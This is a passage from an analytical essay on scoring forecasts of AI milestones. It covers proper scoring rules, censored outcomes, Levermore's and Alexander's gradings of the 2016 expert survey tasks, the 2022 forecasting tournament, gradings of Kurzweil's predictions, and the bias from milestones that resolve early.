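Some scores that look reasonable can reward a forecaster for exaggerating. Suppose a scorer uses the plain distance between the probability and the outcome, without squaring it, so that lower scores are better. A forecaster who is 70% sure that a milestone will arrive can expect a score of 0.42 if she says 70%, but 0.30 if she says 100%. With the Brier score, which squares the distance, she can expect 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she does better by reporting what she believes.

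AI Impacts did not pay its respondents for accuracy, so they had little reason to exaggerate to improve their scores. But properness still matters, because an improper score can rank a forecaster with the wrong probabilities above one with the right probabilities.

A score should be proper, but a proper score can still be useless for comparing forecasters. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a score that is always 42, which is proper because nobody can gain by misstating a belief. Scoring by years of error from the median has a milder form of the same fault. Forecasters minimise their expected error by giving their true median, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) explains for the equivalent "pinball loss", but the spread they give doesn't affect their score.

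Adjusting a score for how hard each milestone is to forecast can also make it improper. One such adjustment divides a group's improvement over a simple reference forecast by the most it could have improved. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from misstating beliefs becomes negligible over many independent forecasts. Subtracting the score of a fixed reference forecast, without dividing, avoids the problem.

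### Keeping scores proper when some events have not come

Statisticians have studied unfinished records most closely in survival analysis, the study of the time until events such as death or equipment failure. Medical studies usually end while some patients are still alive, and other patients leave early. These patients' dates of death are right-censored, as are the arrival dates of AI milestones that no system has reached.

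In 1999, Graf and colleagues adapted the Brier score to this problem. Suppose a scorer wants to test forecasts of death within five years, but half the patients have left the study by then for unrelated reasons. The scorer drops the patients whose five-year outcome is unknown and gives more weight to the others. With *G*(*t*) for the chance that a patient is still under observation at time *t*, the score at checkpoint *c* is

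- (1 − *F*(*c*))² / *G*(*T*) if the patient died at a known time *T*, before the checkpoint;
- *F*(*c*)² / *G*(*c*) if the patient was still alive and under observation at the checkpoint;
- 0 if the patient left before the checkpoint.

A patient known to be alive at five years would count double in this example, standing in for a similar patient who left.

If a list of AI milestones has a single checkpoint and scorers can judge every milestone at that date, *G* is 1 throughout and the formula reduces to the ordinary Brier score. The weights matter only if scorers lose track of some milestones before then, for instance because an annual contest closes or nobody tests new systems on a task.

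Weighting works if the reason for losing track of a milestone is unrelated to when it would arrive. If organisers close a contest because programs are about to win it, the milestones still being tracked are a poor substitute for the lost one. In *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) constructed an example in which the chance of losing track depended on the same characteristics as the event, and the scorer used one set of weights for everyone. The true distribution got a Brier score of 0.220, while a false one got 0.204 and so appeared better.

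If a scorer decides to score a list because several milestones have just arrived, the cut-off date depends on the events, and the forecasts will tend to look too late. Fixing the cut-off in advance avoids this bias.

#### A flawed repair of the CRPS

*Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a version of the CRPS for censored data and claimed that it was proper. This version counts every date if the event has happened, but only the dates up to the cut-off if it has not.

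Rindt and colleagues showed how a forecaster could exploit the difference. If everyone's record ends at the same date, she can claim that the event is certain to happen by exactly that date. If the event has not happened, this claim does not worsen her score, because later dates don't count. If it has happened, she avoids any penalty for doubt about later dates. In one of their examples, a false distribution scored 1.6 and the true one 3.9, where lower is better. The remedy is to stop counting at the cut-off for all events, which *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) derives as part of a general method. With a cut-off of 5.5 years, a Python milestone that arrived in year five then scores about 0.36 and the LEGO task about 0.02.

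#### Guessing the missing outcomes

One way to score forecasts for 2036 now is to fill in the missing outcome with the probability that the event will happen by then, given that it hasn't happened yet. Yanagisawa proved that scores of this kind are proper if that probability is correct, but the scorer would have to know the true distribution to get it right.

Taking the probability from the forecast itself is worse, because the forecast then helps determine the outcome it is scored against. Jonkers and colleagues simulated this with five competing forecasts, one of them the true distribution. In one set-up, the Brier score ranked the true distribution last when outcomes were filled in this way, but first when they were filled in with the correct probabilities.

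#### What the logarithmic score can and cannot do

The logarithmic score handles unfinished records most simply, since it needs no weights or guesses. Rindt and colleagues proved that it stays proper if the scorer uses ln *f*(*T*) for events that have happened and ln[1 − *F*(*c*)] for those that haven't. This again requires that the cut-off be unrelated to the event once the known characteristics are taken into account. For events known only to lie within a range, Jonkers and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Yanagisawa and Akiyama, which develops a strictly proper logarithmic score under further assumptions.

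Zobolas and colleagues found in simulations that, at late checkpoints, the logarithmic score separated good forecasting models from bad ones more reliably than the Brier score. They recommend testing on at least 50 to 100 cases. The 2016 ESPAI list has only 32 tasks, though their advice concerns medical-style data rather than surveys.

No score can test the part of a forecast that covers dates after the cut-off. Two forecasters who agree about every year up to 2026 will have identical scores today, even if one expects the remaining milestones in the 2030s and the other in the 2080s.

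### Drawing a curve through three answers

ESPAI respondents gave three numbers and did not see a curve. Unless the checkpoint falls on one of those numbers, the scorer has to fill in the rest of the forecast, and the score depends on how this is done. The table shows three ways of treating the Python answers. The survey team also used a gamma curve, but the one here is fitted directly to the three median answers by least squares.

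| Method | Chance by year 5.5 | Brier score if reached | Logarithmic score, years 5 to 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round down to the last stated probability | 10% | 0.81 | Minus infinity |
| Straight lines | 24% | 0.57 | −2.46 |
| Gamma curve | About 23% | About 0.60 | About −2.3 |

Straight lines and the gamma curve give nearly the same results. Rounding down gives a different result because it turns the forecast into a step function, which assigns zero probability to the milestone arriving at any time other than years three, ten and twenty.

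The gamma curve fits the Python answers fairly well, but it can fit individual respondents' answers badly. Adamczewski points out that a gamma curve has two parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three. The survey team chose the curve that minimised the squared errors in probability. When no good fit existed, this method often produced a curve close to two of the answers and far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer.

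One respondent, for example, gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The difference is small in squared error, but it multiplies the odds by 777. If the event had still not happened after 150 years, the respondent's own answer would receive a logarithmic score of −2.3 and the fitted curve about −8.5, so scoring the curve would penalize the respondent for confidence that the curve had added.

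Adamczewski estimates that the squared-error method fitted more than 15% of the responses extremely poorly. He recommends either fitting by logarithmic loss, which treats a change from 90% to 99.98% as large, or using more flexible curves that pass through all three points. (His flexible curves are proprietary, but he has published the fitted results.) Neither change had much effect on the combined forecast of all respondents. The choice of curve therefore matters much more for ranking individual researchers than for testing the group.

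Even a curve that passes through all three points involves guesswork at the ends. The Python answers do not specify when the last 10% of the probability falls, or whether some of it belongs to "never". If the milestone had not arrived by year 25, the logarithmic score could be −2.3 or any lower number.

A scorer can sometimes do without a curve. Under the fixed-years framing, respondents gave a probability for year ten, so the Brier score at the ten-year checkpoint uses their own number. For dates given under the fixed-probabilities framing, the pinball loss works directly on the answers. If a respondent gave date *q* for probability *α* and the milestone arrived at *T*, the loss is

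- *α* × (*T* − *q*) if the milestone arrived after *q*;
- (1 − *α*) × (*q* − *T*) if it arrived before *q*.

For a Python milestone that arrived in year five, the losses on the answers of 3, 10 and 20 years are 0.2, 2.5 and 1.5, a total of 4.2. Answers of 9, 10 and 11 years would total 6.7. Like the CRPS, the pinball loss is in years, so distant milestones can dominate a total. For milestones that have not arrived, the scorer has to replace every date after the cut-off with the cut-off.

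### When an early arrival counts against a forecast

An arrival before the median date does not by itself mean the forecast failed. If forecasts are well calibrated, one milestone in four should arrive by the date at which its forecast probability reaches 25%. For the Python item, that date is about year 5.6, so an arrival in year five comes before it.

The Brier score of 0.57 has to be read in the same way. Suppose the true chance of arrival by year 5.5 was 24%, as forecast. The high score would then be bad luck, because even a perfect forecaster would score 0.57 whenever the milestone arrived by that date. The same forecaster would score 0.06 whenever it didn't, for an average of about 0.18.

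A long list of milestones can show whether early arrivals are more than chance. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) describes a test called D-calibration, which divides the probability scale into equal slices and checks whether events fall evenly among them. With twenty milestones and four slices, about five should fall in the earliest slice. If ten did, the forecasts would look too late, because calibrated forecasts would put ten or more there only about 1.4% of the time.

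That percentage is valid only if the milestones arrive independently, which is doubtful for AI. A single advance in language models could bring forward the milestones for writing Python code, writing school essays and answering factual questions. Ten early arrivals might then reflect one advance that the forecasters missed, which would be much weaker evidence against their calibration than the calculation suggests.

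## What published scorings of milestone forecasts found

Few people have scored an old list of AI milestones. The most detailed attempt is Levermore's, which covers the 32 tasks from the 2016 ESPAI wave. Levermore, who worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, concluded in March 2023 that the surveyed researchers had done "a fairly good job", with a Brier score of 0.21. He warned that he had written the post quickly and that his verdicts were partly subjective, but he published every forecast next to its verdict, so anyone can recalculate the score and see what it depends on.

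### Where the 0.21 comes from

Levermore used the median answers under the fixed-probabilities framing, because the earliest date in the other framing, 2026, was three years away. He scored them 5.5 years after the survey, rounding each forecast down to the nearest stated probability. For four tasks, such as writing a best-selling novel, even the 10% date had not arrived, and he rounded those forecasts up to 10%.

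The table sorts his 32 tasks by the probability he used. The expected numbers come from drawing straight lines between the survey answers.

| Probability used | Tasks | Expected to arrive | Judged reached | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (rounded up) | 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 20 | 3.9 | 6 | 5.00 |
| 50% | 7 | 4.2 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 9.2 | 10 | 6.80 |

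Dividing the total of 6.80 by 32 gives 0.2125, which matches his figure. Over 70% of that total comes from six tasks that counted as 10% forecasts but that AI had achieved: transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, making a video of a scene from a new angle, explaining moves in a game, and answering two kinds of open-ended question.

The researchers got the overall pace about right. Levermore estimated by eye that they had expected AI to achieve nine tasks by then, a straight-line estimate gives 9.2, and he counted ten. They were less accurate about which tasks AI would achieve. It achieved fewer of the tasks they thought most likely than they had forecast, and more of the ones they thought fairly unlikely.

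The rounding slightly helped the researchers, although Levermore thought it unfair to them. Using straight lines instead gives a slightly worse score of 0.216. Rounding adds 0.029 to the overall score through the ten tasks that AI had reached, where a higher probability would have been better, and subtracts 0.033 through the other 22, with the largest reduction on Angry Birds.

### Is 0.21 a good score?

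Levermore compared the score with what guessing would get. Answering 50% to everything gets 0.25, and picking percentages at random gets 0.33 on average. Both are easy to beat, because AI had not achieved most of the 32 tasks and anyone who leaned towards "no" would have done better.

A better comparison is a forecast that gives every task the same sensible probability. Ten of the 32 tasks were achieved, so the best constant forecast was 10/32, or about 31%, which scores 0.215. Nobody could have known that number in 2016, but the average of the researchers' straight-line probabilities, 29%, required no hindsight. Giving 29% to every task scores 0.216, the same as the researchers' actual forecasts, so their views on which tasks would come sooner did not improve the score.

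Levermore's rounded forecasts look slightly better on this test, but only because of poker, the one task with a 90% forecast. They score 0.2125, while a constant forecast of 21%, their average, scores 0.225. Without poker, they score 0.219 and a constant forecast of their average scores 0.216.

The researchers scored 0.216, clearly better than the 0.31 that a forecaster who gave every task 0% would have scored. But their score was much worse than the average of about 0.15 expected if the straight-line probabilities had been exactly right. Even with exactly right probabilities, chance would produce a score of 0.216 or worse about one time in twenty if the tasks were achieved independently, and more often if they were achieved in clusters.

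"Fairly good" is a reasonable description of how well the researchers predicted the overall pace of progress, but it is too generous for how well they predicted which tasks would be achieved sooner.

### Moving and shuffling the dates

Levermore had no rival group to compare the researchers with, so he made hypothetical ones by multiplying or dividing every date by 1.2 or 1.5, and scored those. His figures differ between versions of the post, and sometimes between the summary and the body of the same version. None of his figures for the altered dates matches the result of applying his stated rounding rule to his published table.

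| Dates | Original post | Edited post | Recomputed from the edited table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| As forecast | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The researchers' actual dates still score best in the recomputed column, but by a smaller margin. Making every date 1.5 times later worsens the score by 0.03, and making it 1.5 times sooner worsens it by 0.04. Levermore took his larger gaps as a slight reason to distrust forecasts more than 1.5 times earlier or later than the researchers'. The recomputed gaps are in the same direction, but they are hardly larger than the effect of changing one verdict.

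He also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, which gave a score of 0.31. He saw this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas of AI would advance fastest. But the 0.31 came from a single, rather unlucky shuffle. The average over all possible shuffles is 0.27, and about one in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts.

Even the average shuffle is a weak baseline. It still gives 90% to one task and 50% to seven others, but at random, so it scores worse than a constant forecast. The researchers' probabilities correlated weakly with the outcomes (about 0.29 with rounding and 0.24 with straight lines), which was just enough to offset the risk of giving different tasks different probabilities.

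Levermore thought text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. His table supports this. The four tasks that had not been achieved despite at least even odds were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games within 20 minutes, and folding laundry.

### How far the verdicts move the score

Changing one verdict moves the score by 0.025 if the task counted as a 10% forecast, and not at all if it counted as a 50% forecast. This explains why two versions of the result are in circulation. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) originally gave a score of 0.19. Two days later, Levermore reversed two verdicts after the writer Scott Alexander, who was grading the same list, objected to them. StarCraft went from reached to not reached, which had no effect because it was a 50% forecast.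 Explaining game moves went from not reached to reached, which raised the score from 0.1875 to 0.2125.

The evidence for the second change was weak. The task covers any computer game that a machine can play well. Levermore played Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its moves, and then asked it to imagine watching the program Agent57 play an Atari game. ChatGPT gave a clear account of the imagined play, but this doesn't show that it could have explained Agent57's real moves.

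Readers who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* disputed other verdicts. The table lists these disputes and the one over Atari, on which Zhang and colleagues had reached the opposite verdict.

| Task | Levermore's verdict | Opposing view | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school history essay | Not reached | Alexander: reached | 0.2375 |
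| Translating as well as a bilingual person | Not reached | Alexander, at first: reached | 0.2375 |
| Beating professionals at all Atari games | Not reached | Zhang and colleagues: reached | 0.2375 |
| Simple Python code | Reached | Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts: not reached | 0.1875 |
| Transcribing accented speech in noise | Reached | A commenter who tried a sample: not reached | 0.1875 |
| Sorting very long lists | Reached | Stein-Perlman, at first: not reached | 0.2125 |

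The Python dispute is about what it means for the system to be "given" only a specification and some examples. Language models such as OpenAI's Codex were trained on a great deal of public code, including quicksort programs, so Stein-Perlman thought they didn't qualify. Levermore took "given" to mean what the system receives when someone uses it. Both readings fit the wording, and the respondents may well have differed over it in the same way.

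The evidence on the essay task changed within weeks. Levermore cited a teacher who had given two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or lower. Alexander then pointed to essays by Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, and Levermore agreed that they passed. He did not change his verdict, because he didn't count Bing as released in time, but he reported that including it would bring the total to eleven tasks and the score to 0.24.

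If a scorer accepts only the objections that remove tasks, seven tasks count as reached and the researchers score 0.16, narrowly beating the best constant forecast, which scores 0.17. If the scorer accepts only the objections that add tasks, thirteen count as reached and the researchers score 0.29, worse than the best constant forecast's 0.24. So whether the forecasts show any knowledge of the order in which tasks would be reached depends on six disputed verdicts.

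Levermore's 90% interval, from seven to fifteen tasks, allows for even larger changes in the score. If the five extra tasks all counted as 10% forecasts, the score would be 0.34. If three such tasks dropped out, it would be 0.14. This range of 0.20 is more than twice the distance between his actual score and the worst of his altered versions. But the range is extreme, since the score would rise only to 0.24 if the five extra tasks included the four with 50% forecasts that had not been achieved.

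Uncertainty about what labs could have done therefore has a limited effect on Levermore's score. A commenter suggested that Angry Birds was probably feasible and that nobody had bothered to try. Levermore guessed that if the top labs had tried a year earlier, they would have had a 40–50% chance of managing two of these four tasks: Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari task, laundry, and Go with limited practice. Only Go counted as a 10% forecast, so verdicts on the other three cannot change his score.

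### GPT-4 and a second grading

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Metaculus, *When will GPT-4 be announced?*, 2022), less than two weeks after Levermore published his post. He later said that GPT-4 probably met the standard for the essay task. He thought it would be reasonable to count it, since the model seemed to have been complete by February. However, he kept to his rule and didn't rescore the list. By ESPAI's definition, the rule made his total too low, but it stopped him from adding tasks whenever an impressive model came out.

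Scott Alexander published his own grading of the 32 tasks later that year in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted eleven as reached, the extra one being the history essay. He compared the year each was reached with the median forecast date and found the accuracy "mind-boggling". By his count, the researchers had dated six milestones too early and six too late, so they showed no bias in either direction.

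His table doesn't quite support that count. Six milestones came before their median date, and eight came after it or were overdue, if being half a year past the median counts as late. The difference is small and still suggests no large bias. But counting early and late arrivals tests only whether the dates were too soon or too late overall. With his eleven verdicts, the straight-line forecasts score 0.224 and the best constant forecast scores 0.226, so the researchers' ability to tell the tasks apart looks no better than before.

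Alexander was also impressed that the median date for the essay milestone was 2023, the year he judged that AI reached it. The researchers' answers for that task were 2, 7 and 15 years, so they spread their probability over more than a decade. Their forecast fits an arrival in year seven, but it would also fit one in year four or year twelve.

Nobody seems to have published a score for the ten-year checkpoint, which passed in mid-2026. That score could use the fixed-years answers directly, without rounding or linear interpolation.

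### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI or climate and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Unlike the ESPAI respondents, they had incentives to be accurate. They also had four months to argue with one another, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much.

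By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved on four questions. Three concerned scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice test across many subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

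| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, so the two forecasts look almost equally bad. The logarithmic scores, −3.77 and −2.45, better reflect that the experts gave the event nearly four times the probability the superforecasters did. The institute counted the gold-level results of July 2025 as meeting the milestone. Both groups would have scored better under a stricter definition that excluded those results.

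The 2016 ESPAI respondents gave an average probability of 37% to the ten tasks that Levermore judged reached. This doesn't show that they were the better forecasters, because his list also has 22 tasks that hadn't been reached, and a group that expects too much progress loses points on those. The four outcomes in the table are all milestones that were reached, so a forecaster who gave every milestone a high probability would have scored well on them.

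The tournament's forecasts for climate technology, which were too optimistic, provide a partial check on this. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So the participants did not underestimate all new technology. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

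Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the total does not show the experts' advantage on the AI benchmarks. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities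 that change slowly.

A simple rule is therefore harder to beat on some lists than on others. On the 2016 ESPAI list, the "no change" rule gives every task a 0% chance, and the researchers beat it easily. Extending a trend is harder there because nobody had yearly measurements of how close AI was to doing tasks such as folding laundry.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on short-term questions with their views on long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. Short-term accuracy therefore did not help in choosing between the optimists and the pessimists about 2100.

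### Grading Ray Kurzweil

The futurist Ray Kurzweil published many predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), with separate sets for 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI predictions, organised gradings of both sets. The book is also one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014).

Kurzweil gave dates but no probabilities, so the graders could not calculate a Brier score without making them up. They could only count how many predictions came true, and the count depended heavily on who did it. For the 2009 predictions, *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that the harshest group of assessors found 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong's own grading was the most favourable of those he gathered. Kurzweil had claimed 102 correct out of 108 (94%), or 127 out of 147 (86%).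 Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil could not claim more than 50%.

The disagreement was partly about how to score predictions with several parts. Armstrong would call such a prediction weakly true if most of it was right. A reader who required every part to be right put Kurzweil's success rate at 10–20%.

Armstrong split the 2019 predictions into 105 statements and recruited volunteers to assess them. Thirty-four volunteers returned 3,078 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. They judged about a quarter true or weakly true and more than half plainly false. The standard deviation of their answers on a typical statement was about one point, out of a possible two. They all agreed on five statements, rating each one false. Several of these were about virtual reality, such as the prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional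 images.

*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* asked volunteers to ignore how trivial or specific a prediction was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true. This made the work simpler, but the percentage depends on how many safe statements Kurzweil included. The statement with the best average mark was that a human underclass would remain an issue. Armstrong defended it as less obvious in 1999 than it looks. He also argued that even a 30% success rate for the 2009 set was far above chance, because these were not yes-or-no questions. But nobody has worked out what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored on the same list, so Kurzweil's score can't be compared with a baseline equivalent to the constant forecast.

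The volunteers also had to judge each statement as of 2019 and ignore the pandemic. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, which was false in 2019 but true for a time in 2020. A scorer judging as of 2020 would have had to credit him with both predictions, even though they came true because of the pandemic.

### Judges, rules and omissions

| Grading | Who judged | What counted | What it left out |
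|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore, 2016 ESPAI tasks | One author, with corrections from readers | A public achievement by February 2023 | Private work by labs; answers under fixed years |
| Alexander, same tasks | One author, who also cites three judges | The year of first achievement, compared with the median date | Most of each forecast's spread |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The organisers | The outcome of each question by mid-2025 | 134 questions without an outcome |
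| Armstrong, Kurzweil's 2019 set | 34 volunteers | Whether the statement was true in 2019 | How easy each prediction was |

The institute had the least room for personal judgement because most of its AI outcomes were benchmark scores, which are easy to look up. These scores are less informative about practical tasks, and few people need to know when a machine will reach a particular score on MMLU. ESPAI's laundry task matters more to most people, but a scorer has to decide how well a robot must fold.

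More judges don't necessarily make a scoring more accurate. Averaging the verdicts of Armstrong's volunteers could reduce individual mistakes, but not any error caused by the instruction about trivial predictions, which they all followed. A scoring by one person can be just as useful if he shows his work. Within two days, Levermore's readers found two verdicts that he agreed were wrong. His table also shows that his rounding did not put the researchers at a disadvantage and that a constant forecast would have done as well as theirs.

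## Why the milestones reached first give a biased sample

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what year an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The question resolved in July 2025 only because AI systems reached a gold-level score. If none had, the question would still be open and nobody would yet have scored the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3%.

Most milestone forecasts can come true early but can't be scored as false until their deadline. For example, "an AI will fold laundry by the end of 2035" could be settled as true on any day before then, but as false only once 2035 is over. Scoring only the forecasts that already have an outcome therefore counts the milestones already reached and leaves out those that will later miss their deadlines. This is the bias named in the title of Lehmann's *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*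 (2025). The bias reverses if the question is whether AI will still be unable to fold laundry at the end of 2035, because then only a "no" can come early.

### A perfect forecaster who looks wrong

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, and she is exactly right. Suppose also that a milestone that has not yet arrived has the same chance of arriving every year. Since 70% are still outstanding after ten years, that yearly chance is about 3.5%, and the share that arrives within five years is

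1 − 0.7^(5/10) ≈ 0.163

or about 16 milestones.

In year five, those 16 are the only forecasts with an outcome. The forecaster gave each of them 30% and all of them came true, so 30% looks far too low. Their Brier score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, almost twice the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to everything. By year ten, about 14 more milestones have arrived and 70 have not. The average score across all 100 forecasts is now 0.21, which is the best anyone could expect without knowing which milestones would arrive.

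Forecasts of dates have the same problem. If 100 milestones each have a median arrival time of ten years, again with a constant yearly chance, about 29 arrive within five years, since 1 − 0.5^(5/10) ≈ 0.293. All of these are at least five years earlier than the median. By year ten, 50 have arrived, all of them early, because no milestone can be late before then. By year twenty, 75 have arrived, and two-thirds of those were still early.

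The milestones reached first would look much the same even if the forecasts were bad. In the table below, the forecast median is always ten years, but the true median varies.

| True median | Forecast | Arrived by year five | Average time before the forecast median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Too late | 50 of 100 | 7.8 years |
| 10 years | Correct | 29 of 100 | 7.6 years |
| 20 years | Too early | 16 of 100 | 7.6 years |

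In all three cases, a scorer who looks only at the milestones already reached would conclude that the forecasts were more than seven years too late, even though AI was progressing at half the forecast speed in the last case. The scorer could distinguish the cases by counting the milestones reached, but only if they knew how many were on the list.

### Early resolution on forecasting platforms

Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew their true probabilities. Whenever he scored only the settled events before the last deadline had passed, the forecasts looked too low. He then examined 2,018 Metaculus questions that had an outcome by August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after that month, but including them raised the share of events that happened, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. The effect is small because most of the questions had already reached their deadlines.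 On the 2016 ESPAI list, under the fixed-years framing, every outcome before mid-2026 came before its deadline.

Lehmann's other example is a set of 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. One area was given less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7, and in 2019 it had one of magnitude 7.1. At a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance over 30 years is about a 4% chance over the first 11. Among 100 areas with that risk, about four would have had such an earthquake by 2019, and the forecast for each of them would look like a failure.

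The bias can also reveal the answers to test questions. Researchers often test language models as forecasters by asking them about past events as if those events were still to come. If such a test asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the answer must be yes, because a "no" couldn't be confirmed until 2036. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that early outcomes revealed the answer to at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another. In the forum for *The Autocast Competition*, a CodaLab contest for AI forecasters, an entrant suggested that leaning towards "yes" long before a question's deadline could earn a very high score. The organisers agreed that this gave some signal.

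### Are experts always surprised by AI progress?

Even a perfect forecaster would see some milestones reached sooner than forecast. A list of such milestones is the usual evidence for the common claim that AI progress always surprises the experts, but it doesn't show that the forecast dates are too late. To show that, a scorer has to compare the number of milestones reached with the number the forecasters expected by the same date.

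Charles Dillon, a volunteer for Rethink Priorities, made this comparison in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*. Of 41 questions asking when something would happen in AI, seven had an outcome, and six of those seven events had come early. Five had come before the date by which forecasters gave them a 25% chance of happening. Dillon saw that this could be a selection effect, so he checked how likely forecasters had thought each of the 41 events was to happen by then. The expected numbers in the table are calculated from the edges of his probability bands.

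| Forecast chance of arrival by then | Questions | Expected to arrive | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

Seven milestones were reached, which is near the bottom of the expected range, so the forecasters were, if anything, too optimistic about the pace of AI. But the numbers are small, and Dillon thought one of the unresolved questions in the top band perhaps should have counted as a success.

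He also looked at 41 resolved questions on whether a development would happen by a set date. The median forecasts implied about 17 successes, and there were 11. If the questions were independent, there would be 11 or fewer successes about 2.5% of the time. Early resolution can't explain the shortfall, because it adds successes.

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, found a similar pattern across all topics on Metaculus. They used only questions whose deadlines had passed. Events given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time if the outcome had a scheduled date, as with an election, but only 17.1% of the time if they could happen at any time before the deadline. The gap remained when they compared forecasts by the same person and balanced the topics.

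Their explanation is impatience. A forecaster on Metaculus gets her points soon after an event happens, but has to wait for the deadline if it doesn't. Suppose she thinks an event has a 30% chance and values the points for a success 20% more because they would come sooner. Her best forecast is then (1.2 × 0.3)/(1.2 × 0.3 + 0.7), or about 34%. Hoga and Lehmann can't rule out that people misjudge such events. But on a small set of questions with the wording reversed, so that only a "no" could come early, the forecasts were too low, as they would be if forecasters were impatient.

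ESPAI respondents earn no points, so this may not apply to them. It may apply to public commentators, who can be proved right years sooner if they predict fast progress than if they predict slow progress.

The best evidence that forecasts really were too late comes from the tournament's three benchmark questions, on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. With the Olympiad question excluded, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 12% and domain experts gave them 30%. Early resolution can't account for these figures, because the benchmark questions asked for the best score by a set date and would have had an outcome however well or badly the models did.

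The underestimate may partly reflect secrecy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI forecasting two years in* took part in the tournament but recused himself from the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Forecasters without that knowledge underestimated both an existing system and future progress. Their forecasts were still too low, but the reason affects how to correct later ones.

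The benchmark results are good evidence that forecasters in 2022 underestimated language models, but they don't show that experts always underestimate AI. By Levermore's count, labs had reached ten of the 2016 ESPAI tasks after 5.5 years, while the forecasts implied about nine. If experts' dates were generally twice as far away as they should have been, the gap would be much larger. For milestones with a forecast median of ten years and a constant yearly chance of being reached, 50% would be reached within five years instead of the forecast 29%, and 75% within ten years instead of the forecast 50%.

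### Milestones that share a cause

A comparison that includes every milestone can still mislead, because milestones that depend on the same advance are not independent tests. Language models can do at least five of the ten tasks that Levermore judged to have been reached: writing Python, explaining moves in a game and answering three kinds of question.

Statisticians can express the loss of information as an effective number of independent trials. If *n* tasks are equally likely to arrive and every pair has correlation *ρ*, then for measuring the overall pace they are worth

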